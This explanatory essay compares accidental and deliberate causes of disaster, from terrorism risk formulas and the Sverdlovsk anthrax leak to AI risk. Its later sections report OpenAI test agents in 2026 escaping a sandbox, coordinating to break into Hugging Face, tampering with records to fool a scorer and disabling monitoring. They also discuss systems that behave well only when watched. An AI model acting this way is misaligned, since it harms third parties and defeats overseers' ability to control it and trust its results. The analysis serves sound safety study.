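Most attackers don't need to be especially clever. Anderson and Needham report surveys of banks and prepaid electricity meters in which people exploiting blunders by designers and managers caused the great majority of security failures. The designers of one meter system protected the value of customers' tokens but not the price per unit of electricity, so a cheat could set a tiny price and run the meter almost forever. A careless organisation can therefore expect more attacks as well as more accidents.

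### Why past attacks mislead

The risk of an accident is roughly the sum of the risks from every source, but the risk from a well-informed attacker depends mainly on which of the remaining routes is most likely to succeed. If 60% of a factory's accidental fires start in the paint shop, fireproofing the shop would prevent about 60% of them. An arsonist with a 60% chance of succeeding in the paint shop and a 50% chance in the warehouse would always choose the paint shop, so the factory would have no record of attempts anywhere else. If the owners fireproofed the paint shop, he would move to the warehouse, and his chance of success would fall only from 60% to 50%.

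After 2001 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) nevertheless used a formula much like the engineers':

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for the risk of an attack multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) objects that the three numbers are ambiguous and subjective, and that they influence one another. An attacker is more likely to choose a target that is weakly defended and full of people, so nobody can estimate the threat without considering the other two. The formula also doesn't show how much risk a particular defence would remove.

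*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented example in which relying on past attacks leads to choosing the wrong defence. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

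Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row will spend money on stopping A, and if the new defences push the elite attackers towards B, successful attacks will become more common.

Another of their examples concerns what an attacker can find out about a government's defences. An attack on one port has a 30% chance of success, an attack on a second has a 60% chance, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The government can defend one port heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or defend both lightly, which would cut the deaths at either port to 200,000. If the attacker can't find out how the ports are defended, he will choose the second. Defending that port heavily would then save 540,000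 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for defending both lightly.

But suppose he can find out beforehand whether an attack on the second port would work. It would work six times in ten, and in those cases he goes ahead. Otherwise he tries the first port, with a 30% chance of success. Defending only the second port still saves 540,000 lives on average, but defending both now saves 576,000. Defending both therefore becomes the government's best choice, even though it knows no more about the ports than before.

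A forecast can even cause its own failure. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the list may choose the third, because the government will be ready for the top two and the bottom two would probably fail.

### The argument over bioterrorism

The government had used probabilities in this way in 2006 to assess 28 microbes and toxins that terrorists might release. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' own choices, and a computer combined the estimates. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised the government not to base decisions on it. The committee found mathematical mistakes and a disease model far more detailed than the data could support. It objected mainly that the experts had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, when the probability of each decision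 should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

The chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes the committee's alternatives. One is red teaming, an exercise in which people play the terrorists and try to win. Another is a three-step calculation. The government chooses a defence, such as a stock of one vaccine; the attacker sees it and chooses the most damaging attack still possible; and the government responds with what it has bought. Analysts repeat this for every affordable defence and pick the one whose worst outcome is least bad.

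DHS replied that it would adopt all the "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but did not say which ones met that description. Two years later the National Research Council found that the formula was a reasonable way to organise one's thinking about terrorism, but still "not an adequate calculation tool" for it. One agency had set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant when awarding grants because it could not assess them all, so the amounts depended mostly on population.

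Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilities in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, for terrorism as for earthquakes, and that expected losses are a useful first indicator of risk. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the critics' methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for facts that only the terrorists know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

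A counterexample shows that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does. Brown and Cox also used probabilities to solve their own ports example. They asked what the attacker might learn and how he would respond, then calculated the expected deaths. The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. The National Research Council's support for the critics is also not entirely independent, since Brown was one of the committee members who summarised its findings in Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*.

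The critics' approach of planning for the most damaging possible attack also has weaknesses. The attacker may not exist, and a government has no obvious point at which to stop spending. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which considers how likely attacks are. American spending on domestic security rose by more than a trillion dollars in the decade after 2001, and the article calculates that the extra measures would have had to stop more than four otherwise successful attacks a day to be worth the money.

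A later approach, adversarial risk analysis, combines the two sides' methods. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, it differs from standard game theory because it does not assume that attacker and defender share the same knowledge. The defender still estimates the probability of each attack, but does so by analysing the attacker's decision, including what he might know and want.

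### Ten billion buttons

These methods were mostly designed for disasters that a country could survive. For the very worst outcomes, some people think that mistakes are the greater danger. The essay *Error and Terror*, which takes its distinction from the astronomer Martin Rees, imagines ten billion people who each have a button on their phone that would destroy humanity. None of them wants to press it, but each has a one-in-100-million chance of doing so by accident:

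10,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 100 expected mistakes

Someone will almost certainly make a mistake. Even with only 500 buttons, each held by a person with a 1% chance of making a mistake per decade, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving ten years.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that the only danger is a one in 100 million chance of a software bug that would press every button at once. The expected number of presses is still 100, but humanity will almost certainly survive. Although shared causes make a set of safeguards less reliable, they can make a disaster less likely when any one of many people could start it.

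The calculation also doesn't show that mistakes are more dangerous than deliberate attacks. The essay argues that far more people could make a mistake than would attack on purpose, since even a terrorist can slip. But the risk also depends on how likely each person is to press the button. If 101 of the ten billion people were certain to press it deliberately, they would contribute more expected presses than everyone's mistakes put together. Because the button is so easy to press, deliberate attacks would be the greater danger if more than one person in 100 million wanted to end the world, which unfortunately seems quite possible.

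Real technologies also differ from the button because a mistake rarely does as much damage as a determined attacker could. Biology is the main example. Suppose a microbe can cause a global catastrophe only if it spreads easily, usually kills and resists treatment. If one microbe in 100 has each trait, and the traits are independent, one in a million has all three. A scientist who accidentally lets a microbe escape will almost certainly release one that lacks at least one of the traits. Someone who wants a weapon can look for the traits and try to combine them. Similarly, a saboteur can disable three safeguards that would hardly ever fail together by accident.

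Millett and Snyder-Beattie give some support to this argument in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They point out that no known disease combines the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality and resistance to treatment, and that there is often an evolutionary trade-off between transmissibility and lethality. Biotechnology might make such a combination possible. The Soviet weapons programme had already produced microbes that were more virulent and harder to treat.

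The numbers are much less clear. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a risk assessment of research on dangerous viruses that estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance of an accidental pandemic from American laboratories, and rated deliberate misuse about equally serious. They also cite an informal 2008 survey in which experts gave a median 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. But an engineered microbe can escape by accident, so the survey does not separate misuse from error.

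The record of past attacks may understate the danger. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. But studies of chemical and biological terrorism suggest that an attack with ten times as many deaths is still about a third as likely. Nobody knows whether this pattern holds for very large attacks, but if it does, each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before, and most of the danger comes from attacks larger than any seen so far.

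Misuse probably accounts for more of the risk of a biological catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity than accidents do, because such a microbe is so unlikely to arise by mistake. "Mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of the usual molecules, may be an exception. Well-meaning scientists had hoped to create them before others warned that immune systems might not recognise them. Accidents may matter just as much as misuse for outbreaks on the scale of past pandemics, because these don't require a specially designed microbe.

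### Sverdlovsk

The comparison between misuse and well-meant accidents omits a third possibility, an accident with a weapon. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, was not there, but he said that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. The mistake he described closely resembles that of the fitter who forgot to reopen the hand valve.

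The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map of the victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat was unlikely to produce.

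The leak was an organisational failure, and the story about the meat was a deliberate deception if officials knew it was false. But the laboratory had the spores because the state had chosen to make weapons, which makes the deaths hard to classify. Millett and Snyder-Beattie include an anthrax release with at least 66 deaths, apparently this one, among the cases they use to estimate the scale of biological warfare, although the release was not an attack.

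Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the outbreak ended. A contagious weapon could have spread much further. A government has good reason not to release such a weapon deliberately, since the disease might return to its own population, but a missing filter could still let it escape. Both explanations can therefore apply to the same weapons programme, where capable people select a dangerous microbe and careless people release it.

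### Defences against one cause or both

Some defences work without a forecast of which cause will come next. Brown and Cox would rather governments put less effort into guessing where attacks are likely and more into resilience, a system's ability to keep working or recover quickly whatever disrupts it. The table compares several measures on this basis.

| Measure | Against carelessness | Against an adversary |
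|---|---|---|
| Store less of a dangerous chemical | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Keep a different type of backup at another site | Reduces common-cause failures | Gives a saboteur two jobs instead of one |
| Have a second person check each valve | Catches slips | Means a saboteur must deceive or recruit someone |
| Improve checklists and reporting | Prevents forgotten steps | Does little |
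| Vary the guards' routes | Does little | Makes an attack harder to plan |
| Screen orders for dangerous DNA | Does little about leaks | Makes a weapon harder to build |

Vaccines, rapid tests and spare hospital beds also belong in the first group, because doctors can use them without knowing where a disease came from. The National Research Council noticed that American towns applying for anti-terrorism money already understood this. A hospital prepared for a biological attack, for example, can also cope with a large outbreak of food poisoning.

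A defence against one cause is sometimes a better purchase than a defence against both. Suppose that accidents and attacks together cost a company $100 million a year on average. For the same price, the company can buy checklists that prevent 80% of the accidental losses, guards who prevent 80% of the deliberate ones, or smaller tanks that halve both kinds of loss.

| Deliberate share of losses | Checklists save | Guards save | Smaller tanks save |
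|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 million | $0 | $50 million |
| 20% | $64 million | $16 million | $50 million |
| 60% | $32 million | $48 million | $50 million |

If about 20% of the harm is deliberate, as with deaths on airliners, the company should buy the checklists. If the deliberate share could be anywhere between zero and 60%, as with large releases from reactors, the smaller tanks are the safest choice, because they save $50 million whatever the share is.

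Preventing accidents sometimes makes attacks easier, and the reverse is also true. Engineers prevent accidents by telling one another about faults, but a detailed account of how to disable a reactor's cooling would also help a saboteur. Keeping faults secret can lead to accidents. Chernobyl's operators might have acted differently if someone had told them about the fault in the control rods. A plant's owners can reduce the conflict by repairing a fault before they publish the details, but they still have to warn the people who operate the same equipment elsewhere.

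## Artificial intelligence: careless developers, malicious users or hostile systems

Suppose the owners of the invented chemical plant replace the night shift with an AI system that can work the valves and that its developers trained to maximise output. One morning investigators again find the hand valve shut. A developer may have forgotten to tell the system what the valve was for, or an intruder may have ordered the system to shut it. The safety valve also leaks and spoils batches, so the system may have shut the hand valve to raise output, despite instructions not to. In that case the technology itself worked against a safeguard, which no pressure vessel or reactor can do.

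A hostile AI system would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Researchers often say that such a system "wants" or "knows" something, as shorthand for patterns in what it does and writes. An investigator can use these words without deciding whether a machine has a mind. Whether or not it has one, a system that finds ways around safeguards needs different defences from a valve that sticks.

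### Four sources of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind classifies the ways advanced AI could cause severe harm. The table adds an example of each category from the plant.

| Source | Definition | What drives it | At the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hostile user | An intruder orders the system to shut the valve |
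| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | A hostile system | The system shuts the valve to raise output, despite its instructions |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | A complicated world | The system has no record that the valve protects the vessel |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have helped | Incentives and culture | Every plant drops its valve checks because its competitors have |

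"Knowingly" has a broad meaning here, covering both a system that has picked up a harmful habit in training and one that does harm openly. "Hostile" may therefore suggest more malice than the definition requires.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. By "severe" they mean harm to humanity as a whole, and Chernobyl and Bhopal probably fall short of that. Their claim can therefore be true even though carelessness has done far more radiological harm than sabotage. Their argument resembles the one about engineered microbes, that the very worst outcomes seldom happen by mistake, but it is weaker than it sounds because no saboteur has done harm on that scale either.

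The list has no separate row for careless developers. "Mistakes" covers only the system's mistakes, so if a company ignores repeated warnings that its system cheats, and the system then does damage, the case counts as misalignment. That makes sense for engineers choosing technical defences, and Shah and colleagues accept that real cases will mix several sources, but anyone using the list to explain a disaster could easily overlook the company. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, deal with this by treating accidents and corporate indifference as "amplifiers" that make every other kind of risk more likely and more severe. This fits cases like Doel, where lax security made it easier for someone to open the valve.

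### Accident or misuse?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the simpler division many people use, between accidents and misuse, misdescribes most of the existential risk (x-risk) from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He expects companies to release dangerous systems because they gain the profits while everyone shares the danger, much as with climate change. Calling the result an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, when the developers should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but Krueger thinks many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

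Several readers replied that calling something an accident excuses nobody. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, and President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island found plenty of fault. One reader thought "structural" was the more forgiving word, because it implies that no particular person or company was at fault. Another doubted that "recklessness" would work better, since researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else.

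The best reply was that newcomers need the distinction between accident and misuse. When people first hear that AI might kill everyone, they tend to imagine somebody using it to kill, and it takes some effort to explain that the developers might not want this. Krueger answered that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. He seems right, because negligence and recklessness fall between honest error and intent to harm. His critics are right that it is still worth distinguishing intended from unintended harm.

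AI makes this distinction harder to draw, because a system's purposeful efforts may cause harm that no person intended. The word "accident" then covers both a system that overlooks a hazard and one that spends days looking for a way past a safeguard.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. To test how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that it uses in its public products. The models "were told to hack", as KQED put it, but not to break into another company.

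The two fullest accounts came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, which supplies most of the dates in the table. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

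| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared server, and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the server and probed the internal network | Staff on call traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the takeover, repaired the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |
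| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Continued to run | Read that Hugging Face had suffered an attack, and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July |

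About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of its code. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out without knowing who they were.

### What the agents were after

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain secret data, called a flag. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible because the weakness could not be used to obtain the flag. Agents given these exercises began looking for ways to cheat.

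*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. A very hard exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one. Agents with easy exercises may have finished before they had any reason to write, but the figure still suggests that impossible exercises drove the cheating.

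OpenAI's report says that the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they spent most of their effort making a stolen flag look honestly earned. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

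The account by Wijk and colleagues is probably the better one on this point, because they read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did choose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, but Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals. They also could not question the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI had locked away. The FBI's analysts similarly depended on the Navy for their material about Clayton Hartwig, but they had only second-hand evidence of his state of mind, whereas the agents' written reasoning was much closer to a first-hand record.

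The agents' conduct was deliberate by the definition used for Volkswagen, because they acted to deceive. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. Wherever the investigators found an agent explaining why it wanted to alter its records, it was trying to fool the scorer rather than people. Like Volkswagen's managers, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the harm to others was a by-product. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined it because it would help the group.

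The agents were also unusually good at conspiring. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon took part. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs, and some ran experiments that ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results. Copies of one model have much the same dispositions, so if one is willing to join, most of the others probably are too. The agents were worse at secrecy, and left a written record of the whole plot on OpenAI's computers.

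### Whose fault was it?

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that it takes misalignment seriously, has strengthened its safeguards since July, and is being singled out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

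California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In its report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible exercises, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. This sounds like one of Perrow's normal accidents, in which small faults combine in a way nobody planned for.

OpenAI's own chronology makes the combination look less surprising. In May an agent with an impossible task tried to get out of its environment, and others began leaving notes. Staff who investigated the alert on 27 June saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the failure in July did not grasp what the board meant. Turner would have called this an incubation period. The causes were also connected, because OpenAI had trained its research model while the first message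 board was running, so the model could have learned to look for one.

The company's defence that the problem was unexpected is also hard to reconcile with its other defence, that every major laboratory has seen it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the industry.

None of this settles whether anyone at OpenAI was reckless, which depends on what the staff on call believed when they let the test continue. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to examine how the company responded. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that this was "one of 80 known incidents", which would be strong evidence of a pattern if most of the 80 were serious. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

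Carelessness explains why agents received impossible exercises, why testing continued after the alert in June, and why Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The Iowa Attorney General said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its system attacked another company. But carelessness does not explain what happened after the repairs of early July. The agents had a new message board the day after testing resumed, and were soon on the internet again by a different route. Someone who is merely careless does not look for a way around a new safeguard, so in this respect the agents were adversaries.

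Misuse is the explanation that fits worst, because no outsider instructed the agents and OpenAI did not want them to attack anyone. However, a criminal could deliberately use similar agents for attacks, and OpenAI warns that companies should prepare for this.

"I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," Bonta said. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but the machines' behaviour may still have been an important cause. Union Carbide could hope to escape liability by blaming a saboteur, but OpenAI had built and trained the agents itself and was running them on its own computers. If the agents acted as adversaries, the company has a poor excuse, even though their behaviour explains much of the attack.

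OpenAI's later tests suggest that fairly ordinary precautions would have helped. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software used with its public product, the models' tendency to attack the computers around them could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in reporting this result, which makes its products look safe, and it measured the effect after it knew what to look for. But if the figure is roughly right, the company could have prevented much of the hostile behaviour without first solving misalignment.

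### Will AI fail like a schemer or like a mess?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting nonsensically. They divided each model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error.

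Suppose the right setting for the plant's cooling system is 20°C. One AI system always chooses 25°C. Its squared error is 25, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. Another chooses 15°C half the time and 25°C the other half. Its average squared error is also 25, but its choices average 20°C, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. The first system looks as if it has the wrong goal, while the second seems to have no stable goal.

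The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They also compared different sizes of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how the model would act in situations relevant to safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

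Inconsistency made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were markedly less consistent, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent on the hardest questions and sometimes less so, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Combining several answers from a model made its errors more consistent.

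Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, AI developers have more to learn from safety engineers than from counterintelligence officers.

The measure has trouble with deliberate scheming, however. Imagine a system that does its job properly except when it detects that nobody is watching, which happens on a fraction *p* of occasions. Then it sabotages the work. If we score good work as 0 and sabotage as 1, its average score is *p*, so:

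bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), error = p, incoherence = 1 − p

If the system misbehaves only when unwatched, and is unwatched one time in 20, its incoherence is 95%. By this measure it is a hot mess, even though it always follows the same plan. A harmless system that fails one time in 20 because of a loose connection would get the same score. Because a patient adversary acts rarely, the measure would be most misleading for the systems that should worry us most.

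Incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise even as a model makes fewer errors of both kinds. If a model's squared bias falls from 15 to 1 and its variance falls from 5 to 3, its incoherence rises from 25% to 75%. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that bias exists only relative to a target. In most of their tasks, there was a known right answer and a model had little to gain from deceiving anyone, so the results are better evidence about ordinary errors than about what a model would do if it could gain from deception.

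Many of the worst industrial disasters came from organisations that were consistently wrong, which counts as bias under this measure. Every reactor of Chernobyl's type had the same flaw in its control rods, and NASA accepted damaged O-rings flight after flight. Inconsistent AI errors are more like a fitter's lapses, so the comparison with industrial accidents is weaker than it first seems.

The attack on Hugging Face had features of both kinds of failure. Hundreds of agents pursued the same unintended aim for days, which is the kind Hägele and colleagues consider less likely. But the agents also behaved erratically. They crashed their own machines, clashed over shared equipment, and attacked a company to learn about a check that OpenAI had never switched on. An agent's individual actions can be erratic while its aim stays fixed. Still, Hägele and colleagues recommended more research on what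 the agents were doing, which was reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

### An adversary that only needs to be good enough

Stories about AI taking over the world usually feature a brilliant machine. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that writers choose such a machine to persuade readers who expect humans to defend themselves sensibly. The post considers whether a system only slightly more capable than human experts could cause a catastrophe because people respond so badly. It argues that a system does not need brilliant strategy against opponents who keep making basic mistakes.

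The post's evidence is a collection of blunders. A bug at OpenAI once reversed the signal used to train a model, so training rewarded the most sexually explicit text possible, and the team was asleep until it finished. The head of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. The post also describes hypothetical cases in which a ministry orders a company to switch off its safety filters, companies reject a precaution because it raises costs by 2%, and people openly help a hostile system because they find it exciting or profitable.

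A list of embarrassing mistakes doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and people noticed these before they did much harm. The Hugging Face case is better evidence, but it is mixed. Agents with no plan to seize power got a long way because OpenAI responded poorly to several warnings, but a different organisation then caught them. A hostile system may have to get past many defenders, and if five of them each independently have an even chance of missing it, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. But if they all buy the same monitoring software, or all believe the same reassuring report, the chance could be much closer to 50%.

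One reader objected that a mediocre system is less likely to kill everyone, and might instead wreck the chip factories and laboratories that AI depends on, ending its own progress. Another hoped that a frightening near miss would make organisations more careful. Sagan's study of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that it would, as does OpenAI's decision to resume testing two days after it discovered that agents had taken over a server.

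The argument is most useful for showing that carelessness and hostility can both help explain the same failure. An adversary needs less capability to cause harm when the defenders are more careless, so forecasts that consider only how clever AI systems will become leave out the defenders' carelessness.

### Catastrophe without a hostile machine

A machine can contribute to a catastrophe without having aims of its own. In one common account of AI risk, a dangerous system must be highly capable, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help it. But a person can supply the planning and the understanding. The designers of Stuxnet, which had no goals of its own, chose the target, studied the equipment and decided how much damage to do. A government or a terrorist group could direct a far more capable system in the same way, perhaps years before anyone builds one that could plan such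 an attack alone.

Although the person and the machine together still have all three properties, the defences are different when a person is involved. Police can arrest him, and a company can refuse him access. He also has to give instructions, which leave traces, and he can supervise only a limited number of systems at once. The agents in July supervised one another, so they had no such limit.

AI may cause harm that no person or system planned. The researcher Andrew Critch has described a future in which automated companies trade with one another faster than anyone can follow. Each system is acceptable by itself, but together they gradually stop serving human needs. This is a structural risk in Shah and colleagues' sense. The scenario is speculative and would require governments to do nothing for a long time, but looking for malicious users or examining systems one at a time would not reveal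 it.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Writers on AI safety often draw lessons from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The main objection to the comparison is that a reactor cannot conceal its faults. Engineers in Lithuania could find the flaw in Chernobyl's type of control rod because the rod behaved the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it. An AI system, by contrast, might behave well whenever it detected a test. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose answers survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong.

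This would undermine the usual way of showing that something is safe. If a pump starts correctly 3,000 times in a row, engineers can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A system that recognised tests would pass all 3,000 whether it was safe or not, so the results would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and be no evidence that it was safe. Volkswagen's cars are a closer comparison than any reactor. California's regulators caught them by changing the test, but that will work less well against a system that can recognise unfamiliar tests.

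Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train an AI system to avoid whatever behaviour their monitor detects, the system may learn to hide that behaviour instead of giving it up. By contrast, a reactor gets safer when engineers correct each fault they detect.

There is some evidence of such concealment so far, but not much. The agents in July tried to fool an automatic scorer but left their reasoning where people could read it. One of them wondered whether to falsify its record and added, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI was logging them, which gave it evidence that the agents may not have known they were leaving. Such logs will be less useful if future systems learn that people read them. According to Boone, California's suit also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That is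 closer to hiding from people, although the ability to disable monitoring does not prove an intent to deceive.

The nuclear precautions that carry over best are those that don't depend on the system's good behaviour. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and watching what it does. Bunn and Sagan gave much the same advice about people. The two-man rule is harder to copy. A second AI system can check the first, but if both came from the same training they may share the same fault, just as several safeguards can be wrong because one mechanic adjusted them all with the same bad gauge. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Many of those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.
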